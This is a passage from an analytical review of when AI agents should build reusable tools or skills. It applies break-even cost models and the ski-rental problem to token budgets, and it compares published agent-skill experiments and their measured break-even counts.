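IBM's reuse metrics put E at 1.5 and b at 0.2, so a component needs about 1.9 uses to break even and does so on its first reuse. The "rule of three" is more pessimistic. Atwood's *The Delusion of Reuse and the Rule of Three* quotes two versions of it from a book by Robert Glass, one of which says that a reusable component is three times as difficult to build as a single-use one. If development cost rises in proportion to difficulty, E is 3, and with b still at 0.2 the component needs 3.75 uses. That rounds up to four uses, or three reuses. Atwood, a programmer writing from his own experience, thinks the true factor is closer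 to ten.

| Assumption | E | b | Reuses to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's metrics | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A large US air-traffic project, where reusable code often cost double | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Glass's rule of three | 3 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Atwood's order of magnitude | 10 | 0.2 | 12 |
| IBM's E, where a team reuses only the source code | 1.5 | 0.85 | 9 |

The b in the last row comes from Gaffney and Durek, who estimated that a team that reuses only source code saves just 15%, because it still has to do the requirements, design and testing. If it reuses the requirements and design too, b falls to 0.08. An agent that finds an old script, doesn't trust it, and works out from scratch what it does is probably closer to the first case.

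The data behind all this are weak. Frakes and Terry say that nobody had derived these cost-benefit models from data or validated them with data. Users were meant to enter their own values and look at the results. Rothenberger and Nazareth collected eight published estimates of the extra cost of writing generic code, which ranged from zero to 1.2 times the cost of ordinary code. They followed earlier work in using the median, 0.5, which makes the total cost 1.5 times that of ordinary code. Much of the support for the familiar 1.5 figure comes from this median of widely varying estimates from different organisations.

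The scatter in E doesn't matter much. With b at 0.2, the whole range of those eight estimates of E gives a break-even count of one or two reuses. The count depends far more on b, which is harder to measure. One team in the survey couldn't settle whether b should include the time programmers spent learning the component. The team's payoff thresholds ran from two uses for simple data structures to about five for graphs and thirteen for the most elaborate screen component. Managers at Toshiba simply expected a component to be profitable if teams reused it at least three times.

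Many such models make the cost of reuse a fixed fraction of a component's size. Postmus (2009) argues in *The supply chain of enterprise software* that for a ready-made component, this cost depends mostly on how many parameters the user has to set. Postmus also objects to the assumption that someone writes each reusable component from scratch, since in practice teams build reusable components out of other reusable components. Both objections apply to agents. A short function with twenty options can take more tokens to call correctly than a long one with two, and a tool that calls existing tools may take very little to make. The old figures also measure the work of human teams, so they are a poor guide to token counts. The break-even formula still applies, and so does the warning that making a tool general takes extra work, even when nobody has measured how much.

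The other version of Glass's rule says that programmers should try a component in three different applications before admitting it to a library. The trials give them evidence about what later uses will need. A programmer who writes a parser after seeing one file has to guess which quirks other files will have, and seeing three files removes much of the guesswork. Waiting means losing the saving on the first few uses, and computer scientists have worked out how large that loss can get.

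### Building without a forecast

Deciding whether to build a tool without knowing how often it will be used is a form of the ski-rental problem. A skier who doesn't know how many days they will ski can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for b units. The standard rule is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems* (Karlin, Manasse and colleagues, 1990) applies the problem to a computer program waiting for a locked resource. The program can keep checking the lock, which uses processor time, or go to sleep, which uses a fixed amount of processor time when it restarts. It should keep checking until it has used that same amount of time, then go to sleep.

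For the 12,000-token tool, the rent is the 3,000 extra tokens the agent uses each time it does a piece of work directly. The break-even count is four, so the agent should do the first three pieces of work directly and build the tool when the fourth arrives.

Comparing the rule's avoidable token use with that of an agent that knew the future shows how badly the rule can do. That agent would use 3,000 tokens per piece of work if there were fewer than four pieces, and 12,000 to make the tool otherwise. If the work stops after one, two or three pieces, the rule uses the same number of tokens as that agent. If the work reaches a fourth piece, the rule uses 9,000 + 12,000 = 21,000 tokens against 12,000, which is 1.75 times as many, however long the work continues. In general the ratio is 2 − s/C, where C is the number of tokens needed to make the tool and s is the number saved per use, so it never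 reaches two.

Building earlier or later makes the worst case worse. The worst case is always that the work dries up just after the agent has built the tool:

| Agent builds on | Avoidable tokens if the work then stops | With hindsight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st piece of work | 12,000 | 3,000 | 4.0 |
| 2nd | 15,000 | 6,000 | 2.5 |
| 3rd | 18,000 | 9,000 | 2.0 |
| 4th | 21,000 | 12,000 | 1.75 |
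| 5th | 24,000 | 12,000 | 2.0 |
| 6th | 27,000 | 12,000 | 2.25 |

As the tool gets more expensive relative to each use, the best ratio a fixed rule can achieve approaches two. An agent can do better by choosing at random when to build. Karlin and colleagues found randomised rules whose expected cost approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the lowest cost possible with hindsight, provided that the sequence of work doesn't react to the agent's choices. For the tool in the example, the agent would build on the first piece of work with probability 15%, on the second with 21%, on the third with 27% and on the fourth with 37%. Its expected avoidable spending would then be at most 1.46 times the minimum possible with hindsight.

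All these ratios leave out the 2,000 tokens that each piece of work takes even with the tool. Including them lowers the worst-case ratio for building on the fourth piece to 1.45 (29,000 tokens against 20,000). However, the guarantee assumes that the tool never breaks and that listing it takes no tokens.

The rule bases the decision to build on tokens the agent has already spent, but it avoids the sunk-cost fallacy because it uses them only as a count of demand. Whether that count is informative depends on how the work arrives. If the agent knows there is always a 90% chance of another piece, it can expect ten pieces including the present one, and it should build at once. If it knows the chance is always 50%, it can expect two and should never build. Waiting teaches it nothing in either case. Waiting helps when the agent doesn't know which kind of work it is facing, because each new piece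 is evidence that the work is frequent.

### Counts that start again with every task

The rule works only if the agent keeps its count for as long as the demand for the tool lasts. In the previous section's example, each task contained two pieces of work suited to the tool. If the agent's memory is wiped between tasks, its count restarts each time and never gets past two. The count therefore never reaches four, and the agent never builds the tool.

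Over a hundred tasks, an agent whose count resets with each task does two hundred pieces of work directly and uses 600,000 avoidable tokens, fifty times what building the tool would have taken. The factor-of-two bound no longer holds, and no other fixed bound does either, because the ratio grows with every task. If the count had carried over, the agent would have built the tool halfway through the second task.

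Even with a lasting count, an agent with a per-task objective would still have an incentive not to build, because building at the fourth piece of work would leave it 9,000 tokens worse off. An operator who wants the guarantee has to lengthen the episode or have other software keep the count and decide when to build the tool.

### Where a forecast could come from

The ski-rental rule is for agents that know nothing about the future, and most know something.

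The decision is easiest when the agent can see a queue of tasks. If nine of forty waiting tasks need the general parser, it saves 27,000 tokens, less 4,000 for listing and 8,000 for the extra work, for a net saving of 15,000. The agent has little to guess, though reading the queue uses some tokens and tasks may change before the agent reaches them.

Past frequencies are easier to get but much noisier. In the example above, a tool needed by 3% of tasks never breaks even, while one needed by 5% breaks even after 160 tasks. An agent can't reliably distinguish these two rates from a record of 100 tasks. If the true rate is 3%, four or more of the 100 tasks will need the tool about 35% of the time. If it is 5%, three or fewer will need it about 26% of the time. The agent should also leave out the current task, which prompted it to consider the tool. Counting that task would bias the estimate upward,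 badly when the record is short.

Even a simple rule based on past demand can limit wasted effort. In the traces of multiprocessor programs that prompted their work, Karlin and colleagues noticed that demand varied greatly between programs but hardly at all within one, so they proposed a rule that adapts to recent history. For an agent that needs a new tool for each batch of work, the simplest version is to build at the start of a batch if the previous batch would have justified a tool, and otherwise to wait as the ordinary rule prescribes. Karlin and colleagues proved that this uses at most three times the resources of the best choice in hindsight, even if history is misleading. If batches come from a fixed distribution and the agent learns it, the factor falls to about 1.58. For an agent that serves one accounts department, last month's files are probably a good guide, but a system serving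 thousands of unrelated users should keep separate counts.

The user may also say how often a task recurs, for example that forty of these files come in every month. Such a forecast could be more informative than a long log, but it could also be wrong. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) works out how far to trust a forecast without assuming anything about where it comes from. Full trust means building at once if the forecast reaches the break-even count and never building otherwise. This is the best possible choice when the forecast is right. When the forecast is too low, the loss has no limit, and two hundred pieces of work would again use 600,000 avoidable tokens.

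Their remedy is a setting λ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast reaches b, the agent builds on use λb, and if it falls short, the agent waits until use b/λ (both rounded up). With λ at one half, the agent in the example builds on the second piece of work after a high forecast and on the eighth after a low one. Its avoidable spending is at most 1 + λ = 1.5 times the minimum possible with hindsight when the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ = 3 times that minimum when the forecast is wrong. If the forecast were two and two hundred pieces of work arrived, the agent would now spend 33,000 avoidable tokens. An operator could treat a language model's own guess about future demand in the same way, which seems wise because little is known about how accurate those guesses are.

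Cai and colleagues use a dispatcher that first looks for a tool that fits each request. If there is none, a strong model or a person solves the request, and the dispatcher stores it until there are enough similar ones to make a tool. They don't say how many are enough, but each tool in their experiments took six examples to write and test, which suggests at least six. With the prices assumed earlier, a tool broke even at eight problems, so the ski-rental rule would build on the eighth request. Building on the seventh would have almost the same worst case, about 1.93 times the cost of the best choice in hindsight, so the need for examples happens to impose a sensible delay. The dispatcher also works across tasks, so its count doesn't restart with each one.

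In tests on random mixtures of problem types, the dispatcher picked the right existing tool 95% of the time and correctly judged whether a request needed a new tool 96% of the time. But the types were as different as sorting words and scheduling meetings. Real requests overlap more, and a dispatcher that classifies similar requests as different types will undercount how often each type recurs. The tests also checked only whether the dispatcher recognised requests that had already arrived, not whether it could forecast future ones.

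*SkillsVote* relies mostly on the model's judgement. After a task, one model breaks the record of the work into subtasks and notes what succeeded and why. Another receives the successful subtasks and decides whether to create a skill. Liu and colleagues instruct it to create one only if the discovery forms an independent capability and "should be retrieved on its own in future tasks". It should skip anything too task-specific, unstable, weakly supported or narrow, and prefer skipping to creating a weak or redundant skill.

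This amounts to a rough judgement about p. The model gets no task queue, no cost figures, and no record of how often similar work has come up beyond the subtasks themselves, so it can't estimate m, G or r. It might well create a skill that is reusable in principle for work that nobody will ask for again. The instructions are mainly meant to keep bad advice out of the library, though, and for that purpose the quality of the evidence matters more than how often the skill will be needed.

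Some evidence suggests that being selective helps. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 58.4% without skills, 59.6% with *SkillsVote*, and 55.8% with a simpler method that turned finished work directly into skills. However, these results come from single attempts at each task. The simpler method also let the model leave the library unchanged, so that option alone can't explain the difference between the two methods. *SkillsVote*'s analysis of subtasks and its choice of skills before each task probably contribute.

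The prompt in *SkillClaw* (2026) also lets a model skip, and it comes closer to addressing the saving s. Under its instructions, a new skill should record facts about the environment, such as addresses, data formats and the quirks of particular tools, and leave out good practice that the agent would follow anyway. A skill that repeats such practice saves nothing, however often the agent opens it. By contrast, the prompt for one experiment in *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) requires exactly one skill from each set of records, general enough for similar tasks. The researchers have already decided to build, so the model only has to estimate how general the skill should be.

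## Break-even counts measured in agent experiments

To decide whether to build a tool, an agent needs to know how much each use would save as well as how often it would use the tool. Many papers on agent skills focus on success rates and omit at least one of the three costs in the break-even formula. Where all three are available, break-even counts range from 1 to 80 uses, and some skills never break even.

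### Skills that saved time but not tokens

EvoClawBench, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, has 100 tasks, each containing several similar sub-problems, such as five log files to analyse. An agent attempts each task in three ways. In the first, it works directly. In the second, it writes a skill and then uses it to do the task. In the third, it does the task, writes a skill from a record of that run (including the grader's verdict), and then repeats the task in a fresh workspace.

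Peng and colleagues added up the cost of every step for 12 of the tasks. They ran GPT-5.4 mini once per task and method in an agent program called OpenClaw.

| | Working directly | Skill written before the task | Skill written after a first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 84 | 270 | 306 |
| Money | $1.26 | $3.75 | $4.13 |
| Time | 18 minutes | 41 minutes | 50 minutes |

These totals were bound to be high because they include writing the skills as well as using them once. But even the runs with a finished skill used at least as many tokens and cost at least as much money as direct work, so those skills never break even in either unit. The average score also fell slightly from the 81% the agent achieved by working directly.

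The skills saved some time. They break even after 14 uses if the agent wrote them before the task, and after 9 if it wrote them afterwards. The published totals and the count of 14 imply that writing the skills took about 25 minutes for all twelve tasks, and that each later pass through the tasks saved a little under two minutes, or 10% of the time that direct work took.

A saving that small, measured once, could be chance. In a separate check on four tasks, Peng and colleagues gave agents the usual instructions for reusing a skill, but the skill was empty. Those agents scored almost 20 points higher than agents working directly and used a third fewer tokens. The researchers think the reuse prompt, the fresh context and ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the gains credited to skills.

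The test otherwise favored skills. Each skill was tested on the exact task it was written for, with the same input files. The prompt for direct work also included an instruction to solve each sub-problem "independently from scratch", which should have made direct work look less efficient.

Results on the full benchmark varied a lot between models. In a second agent program, nanobot, MiniMax-M2.7 improved from 91.0% to 94.5% when it wrote skills after a first attempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 77.8% to 4.8% when it wrote them beforehand. Across the five models, writing the skills and then doing the task took 2.5 to almost 5 times as many tokens as doing the task directly.

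### The same skills against two baselines

The most favourable break-even counts for skills that agents write themselves come from *MUSE-Autoskill*. It tested GPT-5.5 in several agent programs, three of which wrote skills: Codex, Claude Code and the paper's own system, MUSE. The 75 tasks came from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that checks answers automatically. Each agent first attempted a task without a skill. If the attempt produced something usable, the agent turned the record of that attempt into a skill and then did the same task five more times with it.

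MUSE and Codex each produced usable skills for 47 tasks, and Claude Code for 44. The paper reports break-even counts only for MUSE, comparing its skills with skills written by people. The paper's median token figures also make it possible to calculate break-even counts for Codex and Claude Code, and to compare using a skill with having none. Token figures are in thousands.

| | MUSE | Claude Code | Codex |
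|---|---|---|---|
| Making the skill | 364 | 557 | 446 |
| One run, no skill | 579 | 503 | 325 |
| One run, human-written skill | 638 | 625 | 365 |
| One run, own skill | 499 | 352 | 922 |
| Uses to break even against a human-written skill | 2.6 | 2.0 | Never |
| Uses to break even against no skill | 4.6 | 3.7 | Never |

MUSE's break-even count is three when compared with human-written skills and five when compared with no skill, because the human-written skills made its runs longer. Those skills also improved its accuracy, so an operator who already has them might reasonably use the lower count, but the higher count applies to an operator who has none.

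Measured in time, MUSE's skills break even on the first use. Writing a skill took 156 seconds, and using it saved 295 seconds per run compared with no skill. The researchers also gave MUSE's skills to a fourth agent, Hermes, which was already much faster without help. Hermes saved 73 seconds per run, so the same skills would need three uses to break even. The saving depends on both the tool and the agent using it, so an operator who gives a library to a different agent should measure the saving again.

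### Why some tools have no break-even count

Codex used 597,000 more tokens per run with a skill than without one. Including the tokens used to write the skill, the extra total is about 1.04 million after one use and 6.4 million after ten. Because the saving per use is negative, the break-even formula gives −0.7 uses, which has no practical meaning.

If a tool saved exactly zero tokens per use, the agent's loss would stay at the tokens spent making it, however often the agent used it. A longer episode doesn't help in either case. If reward falls with every token, an agent that would have to keep using Codex's skills has more reason to avoid them when its episode covers ten tasks than when it covers one. An agent that can abandon a bad tool loses the tokens it spent making the tool and finding out that it was bad.

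Better answers could still justify the extra tokens. Codex's accuracy rose 4.3 percentage points with its own skills, from 71.5% to 75.8%, but each use took an extra 597,000 tokens. That is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth at least about 14 million tokens, not counting those used to write the skill. Codex's skills also saved 521 seconds per run and took 229 seconds to write, so they saved time overall from the first use. That would make them useful to someone waiting for the answer, but probably not to someone paying for the tokens.

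### Skills used in the task that produced them

An agent can also write a skill and use it immediately, in the same task. Li and colleagues tested this on all 87 of their tasks. Agents wrote skills with the help of a standard skill-writing guide and then had to solve each task with only those skills. Success rates fell below those of agents with no skills in all three of the combinations tested:

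| Agent and model | Success without skills | Change with self-written skills | Change with human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | −8.1 points | +18.2 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | −11.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | −11.5 points | +24.8 points |

When Li and colleagues examined the runs, they found skills that the agent never opened while solving the task, and skills whose contents were wrong but stated with confidence. Writing skills had also displaced some of the work on the task itself. If a success is worth 10,000 tokens, as in the parser example, the lost accuracy is equivalent to 810 to 1,150 tokens per use. A skill would have to save more than that per use before it began to offset the tokens spent making it.

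The same model and agent program did better in *MUSE-Autoskill*, where the score for Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 44.8% to 47.5% with its own skills, even though the researchers scored every task without a usable skill as zero. The most likely reason is that Codex wrote those skills after working through the task, when it had seen what worked. However, Peng and colleagues found no consistent advantage in writing skills after an attempt, and their agents also wrote skills from failed attempts.

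In finance tasks, writing a skill within the task roughly doubled token use and left accuracy almost unchanged. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested agents on 12 kinds of investment task, such as building a portfolio or estimating losses under stress. In one condition, the agent had to write one to three skill documents, reload them and then answer, all within 12 turns. Across eight models and 5,280 attempts per condition, median token use rose from 19,952 without skills to 40,034 when agents wrote their own. The average score rose from 0.366 to 0.371, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

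This experiment is effectively a one-task episode, and an agent trained on it with a penalty for token use would learn not to write skills. It doesn't show what would happen over several tasks, because the extra 20,000 tokens include both the writing and any saving or loss from the first use. If reusing the documents saved 2,000 tokens on each later task, the agent would need roughly ten reuses to break even, and if reuse saved nothing, it never would. Bek and colleagues point out that skills might help more if agents could keep, test and correct them over many tasks.

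Human-written documents alone raised the average score by 0.056, while ready-made computational tools alone raised it by 0.195. Agents in the self-written condition wrote documents, so they may have been producing the less useful kind of help. Even good documents can lower scores when turns are limited. On stress testing, agents with tools alone scored 0.469, but those that also had documents scored 0.281, because finding and reading the documents used up turns.

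The choice between mean and median can also matter. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports means, which reverse the result for human-written skill packages. These packages raised median use by about 2,600 tokens per task but lowered mean use by about 3,400. If such a package took 34,000 tokens to make, it would break even after ten uses by the mean and never by the median. The counts calculated from *MUSE-Autoskill* use medians, so they may be misleading about an operator's total bill, which depends on the mean.

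### Tokens against GPU time

Wei and colleagues' earlier finding that tools saved tokens but took more GPU time came from a steady stream of suitable requests. Their measurements of two tools show how this can happen. Each tool is a Python function that answers one kind of request without calling the model, so it completely replaces the direct work.

| Tool | GPU time to answer directly | GPU time to make the tool | Uses to break even, in tokens | Uses to break even, in GPU time |
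|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 77 ms | 378 ms | 2 | 5 |
| Pyramid | 54 ms | 4,294 ms | 3 | 80 |

Making the Pyramid tool took less than three times the tokens of a direct answer but 80 times the GPU time, probably because a GPU can process prompt tokens together but has to generate a program one token at a time. The counts also assume that running a finished tool uses no computing resources. This is reasonable for GPU time, since the functions run on CPUs, but it leaves out the CPU time.

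In the steady-demand tests, each block had 48 requests. Even if all 48 had needed the Pyramid tool, it wouldn't have broken even on GPU time within the block, although it would have broken even on tokens by the third request. Whether an episode is long enough for a tool to break even can therefore depend on the unit measured. A designer who penalizes only token use, because tokens are easy to count, might train an agent to make tools that slow down the whole service.

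When Wei and colleagues used a rule based on GPU time to decide when to build tools, they sharply cut the extra GPU activity but lost 32 correct answers that would have arrived on time. In another test, under steady demand, their scheduler built tools and returned 171 of 192 answers correctly and on time, using 23,447 tokens. A system that built no tools returned 53 and used 72,351 tokens. Some of the GPU time therefore improved the service.

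Some tools worked but were not worth making. Across these tests, the scheduler used 5,649 tokens on nine tools that brought no positive return. A simpler rule, which checked only that enough time remained to finish building, used 8,711 tokens on 13 such tools.

### Skills from a stronger model, and the cost of listing them

Results are better when a strong model makes the skills and weaker ones use them. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), Chalef, Evans and colleagues at Zep AI tested their own skill-making service this way. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each task first, and the service turned its successful runs into skills. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then did the same tasks with and without the skills. The skills raised success rates by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points, with most of the gains on tasks that Opus had solved.

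These gains are measured against the weaker models working alone. Whether the skills save money depends on what it would cost to send every task to the strong model, as with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in the work of Cai and colleagues. The cost of making the skills may also need to include the strong model's runs. The company has an obvious interest in the result, and its main tests repeat the tasks that produced the skills. In a separate experiment on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, skills made from a small model's own runs gave gains similar to or larger than those earlier work reports from repeatedly retraining the model.

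The set-up also shows how a library can add to the cost of each task. For AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, Chalef and colleagues put the names and descriptions of all 62 skills in the system prompt, the instructions sent with every call to the model. The agent opened a skill's full text only if it chose to.

If each of the 62 entries took 40 tokens, the list would add 2,480 tokens to every call, or about 50,000 over a 20-call task. That would offset more than half of the 80,000 tokens MUSE's skills saved per task. A provider's discount for repeated input would reduce the bill, but the model would still have to process a longer prompt.

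At that rate, listing a single skill takes 800 tokens per task. The AppWorld skills cover 48 task families. If each family comes up equally often and a skill serves just one, the skill has to save 38,400 tokens per use to offset its listing.

An operator can avoid most of this by listing only the skills for the kind of task at hand. Chalef and colleagues used this filter in another benchmark, on business operations, and agents saw an average of 44 out of 275 skills. With the same filter on AppWorld, an agent would typically have seen one or two. The saving depends on identifying the kind of task correctly, since an agent can't choose a skill the filter hides.

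### Why the counts differ

The table below gives the break-even counts in whole uses. The counts for *MUSE-Autoskill* compared with using no skill are based on its median costs. The table omits the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Bek and colleagues because neither separates the cost of making a skill from the cost of using it.

| Study and tool | Compared with | Uses to break even, in tokens | Uses to break even, in time |
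|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, skill written before the task | Direct work | Never (nor in money) | 14 |
| Peng and colleagues, skill written after a first attempt | Direct work | Never (nor in money) | 9 |
| *MUSE-Autoskill*, MUSE's skills | Human-written skills | 3 | 1 |
| The same skills | No skill | 5 | 1 |
| The same skills, used by Hermes | No skill | Not available | 3 |
| Claude Code's skills | No skill | 4 | 2 |
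| Codex's skills | No skill | Never | 1 |
| Wei and colleagues, Bits tool | Direct answer by the model | 2 | 5 (GPU time) |
| Wei and colleagues, Pyramid tool | Direct answer by the model | 3 | 80 (GPU time) |

These results are easier to compare when the tokens or time spent making the skills, and the amount saved per use, are divided by what one direct run takes. MUSE's skills took 0.63 of a run to make and saved 14% of the tokens. Claude Code's skills took 1.1 runs to make and saved 30%. The skills that Peng and colleagues' agent wrote before the task took about 1.4 runs' worth of time to make and saved 10%.

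Apart from the GPU time for Wei and colleagues' two tools, making a tool took the equivalent of about three direct runs or fewer. Savings per use varied more, from everything a direct run takes to less than zero. To reach break-even sooner, an agent should therefore usually try to make the tool more effective before trying to write it with fewer resources.

That saving depends on how similar the tasks are. In the tests that produced these counts, agents repeated the same task or answered requests of one narrow kind. A function can replace the model entirely when every request has the same form. When the work varies more, the agent has to check whether the tool still applies and adapt it. If MUSE's skills saved only half as much on a related task as on the original, they would break even after ten uses instead of five.

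Some evidence suggests that agent-written skills are less useful on broader sets of tasks. SkillLearnBench, another benchmark in *MUSE-Autoskill*, has 20 tasks with several versions of each. MUSE's own skills raised its accuracy from 43% to 48%, while human-written skills raised it to 72%. Part of that gap comes from tasks that the researchers scored as zero because MUSE had no usable skill for them.

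A tool's quality can matter even when the task is identical. One of MUSE's skills, for controlling a simulated heating system, recorded a calibration method that had worked once. In fresh runs, the method sometimes produced settings that were too unstable, and success fell from 80% to 20%. Another skill, for writing a data-processing job, recorded the conventions of the project's existing code, so the agent didn't have to search for facts it couldn't easily work out. Success rose from 20% to 100%.

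A skill's length is a poor guide to its quality. Among the human-written skills in Li and colleagues' study, compact ones raised success by 19.0 points and exhaustive ones by 0.7. But MUSE's skills were both the longest and the most accurate among the three agents, with a median length of 310 lines. The extra lines mostly covered file formats, known failures and checks.

Break-even counts also depend on what the researchers included in making the skill. The 364,000 tokens for a MUSE skill don't include the original run it came from, which took about 579,000. If an operator ran the task only to produce a skill, making it would take 943,000 tokens, and the break-even count compared with using no skill would rise from 5 to 12. If Peng and colleagues' count of 9 covers only the time spent writing the skill, adding the first attempt would raise it to between 18 and 20.

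## How often agents reuse the tools they write

In the last section's experiments, the tools that saved as many tokens as they took to write did so within two to five uses. But the researchers usually decided how often an agent would use each tool. When agents decide for themselves, they write many scripts that they run only once and a few that they run in more than a hundred tasks. Even those few haven't reliably lowered the number of tokens used.

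### Scripts run once and scripts run again

*CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets a model act only through terminal commands and gives it a folder for saving files. Lu and colleagues used it to run GPT-5.6 Sol on 105 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop jobs. The agent saved executable code in 89 of the tasks, averaging almost nine files in each, for a total of 776. It ran 192 of these files (24.7%) in at least two separate commands.

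When an agent runs a script only once, the script is usually just how it did the work. In one task, the agent had to find medical records from 2024 among the files on a desktop. It wrote a short script that combined 13 scanned documents into one labelled sheet, then read them all at once. If writing the script took fewer tokens than opening 13 images would have, it was worth writing even if the agent never expected to use it again, like the throwaway script in the opening example. A script needs reuse to justify it only if the agent could have finished the current work with fewer tokens without it.

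The 24.7% figure is a rough measure of investment. A script counts as reused if it appears in two commands, even if the agent ran it again only because it had crashed and been repaired. A script that processes fifty files in one command doesn't count. Some of the tools in the last section would also need more than two runs to save as many tokens as they took to make.

Some of the agent's tools clearly got further than that. To file a travel claim, the agent had to match receipts in an email account against charges in a bank account. It wrote an 18-line program to open an email by its subject and a 12-line program to search the bank's transactions, and called the two programs a total of 13 times. In another task, it wrote a 37-line program that finds a named button on a web page and clicks it, then ran the program 15 more times. Including the 115-line helper it relied on, the program took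 about ten lines of code per click. These cases are probably not typical, because Lu and colleagues picked them as illustrations.

In a separate test, they told the agent not to change files from the terminal. Its average score fell from 67.9% to 55.5%, and its cost per task rose from $4.40 to $4.90. But this rule stopped the agent from both saving scripts and editing documents directly, so the drop doesn't measure the value of tools.

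### A prompt that asks for tools for the present task

A prompt can direct an agent to make tools for the current task. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds instructions for writing Python tools to mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that lets a model repair software through terminal commands. Under these instructions, a tool "does not need to be general", and the agent should think about how the tool can help with the current task. After every step, the agent receives another message asking it to consider whether to create a tool. The agent loses its tools at the end of each task.

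They tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Model | Solved, plain agent | Cost per issue | Solved, with tool-making | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | $0.04 | 63.0% | $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | $0.28 | 68.4% | $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | $0.56 | 75.4% | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | $0.46 | 77.4% | $0.48 |

Only GPT-5 became cheaper to run, by one cent. *Cost-of-Pass* divides cost by success rate. By that measure, the cost of a solved issue fell from 43 to 39 cents for GPT-5, stayed at 62 cents for Gemini 3 Pro, and rose from 79 to 90 cents for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude, each additional solved issue cost $2.50, which most software companies would pay. So making tools within a single task can be worthwhile for the extra solutions, even when it doesn't save money.

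The tools may not account for all of the improvement. On a sample of 50 issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 31 without tool-making, 32 when the opening prompt asked for tools, and 38 when it also received the reflection message after every step. Yet that message raised the average number of tools only from 2.92 to 3.28 per issue. Xia and colleagues think it led the agent to write tools better suited to the issue. Reflecting after each step might also have helped by itself, but they didn't test a reflection message that didn't mention tools. Weak models could do much worse with the new instructions. GPT-5 nano's solve rate fell from 44% to 14% on the same sample, often because it got stuck in a loop.

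Some of this tool-making was also compulsory, because the prompt requires the agent to write at least a simple tool for editing files. That would account for about one of its three tools per issue. At 3.28 tools per issue, the agent would write about 1,640 tools over 500 issues. When Xia and colleagues compared the tools' code, many fell into groups for editing, viewing and searching files. The agent kept writing similar tools because it started each task without the ones it had written before. Xia and colleagues suggest saving the useful ones for later tasks as future work.

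### Tools that agents kept for later tasks

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tests reuse across tasks more directly. Agents did the tasks one after another, with a folder for tools that persisted between tasks. The prompt encouraged them to write reusable tools and call them in later tasks, but didn't require it. Other agents did the same tasks with only bash, the standard command line on Linux. The tasks included 174 from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, and 480 from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law.

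| Benchmark and model | Tools written | Used at all | Used in a later task | Tokens per task, bash alone | Tokens per task, with the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 21 | 19 | 12 | 264,000 | 249,000 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 377,000 | 436,000 |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 32 | 29 | 14 | 215,000 | 237,000 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 176,000 | 228,000 |

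Altogether, the agents wrote 75 tools and used 42 of them in later tasks, a far higher share than the CUAWright agent reused within its tasks. They also wrote far fewer tools, about one for every 17 attempts. The counts aren't quite comparable, because Lu and colleagues counted every executable file the agent saved, while Mak and colleagues counted only the main Python files in the lasting folder.

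Agents used a few tools very often. They used a script for extracting text from documents in 254 of the 960 attempts on APEX-Agents, and a script for reaching the firm's file store in 122 of the 348 attempts on TheAgentCompany. Those totals combine two models, which may each have written a script of the same name. Even if they did, one version of the text extractor served at least 127 tasks. That is well above every finite break-even count in the last section, including the 80 uses one tool needed to offset its GPU time.

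The folder still didn't save tokens in three of the four combinations. These totals include the tokens used to write the tools, but writing them can't explain the increase. GPT-5.5 used 52,000 more tokens per task on APEX-Agents, or about 25 million over 480 tasks. It wrote ten tools, so to account for the increase, each would have had to take about 2.5 million tokens to write, about seven times as many as one of MUSE's skills. Most of the extra tokens must have come from having or using the folder, or from chance differences between the runs.

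Extra steps are a likely cause of the higher token use. With the folder, the median number of tool calls per task rose from 7.5 to 9.5 on APEX-Agents and from 12.8 to 14.2 on TheAgentCompany. The tools did shorten the commands, from a median of 12 lines to 5 on APEX-Agents. But a model has to process the earlier conversation again at every step, and this repeated input makes up most of the tokens it uses. With bash alone, GPT-5.5 wrote only about 5,000 of the 176,000 tokens it used per task. An agent that writes less code but takes two more steps can easily use more tokens overall.

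On APEX-Agents, attempts that called a saved tool used a median of 31,400 more tokens than the same tasks with bash alone, while attempts that didn't call one used 8,500 more. This doesn't prove that calling the tools was wasteful, since a long attempt gives the agent more chances to call one. Bash alone is also a demanding baseline, because both models can write a few lines of code for the job at hand with very few tokens, so a saved tool can save little.

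Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany was the exception. It used about 6% fewer tokens with the folder, saving roughly 2.6 million in total after counting the tokens used to write all 21 tools, but its average score fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. Across both models, the folder changed the score by −1.6 points on TheAgentCompany and −0.2 points on APEX-Agents. Both confidence intervals include zero, so Mak and colleagues found no detectable gain in quality.

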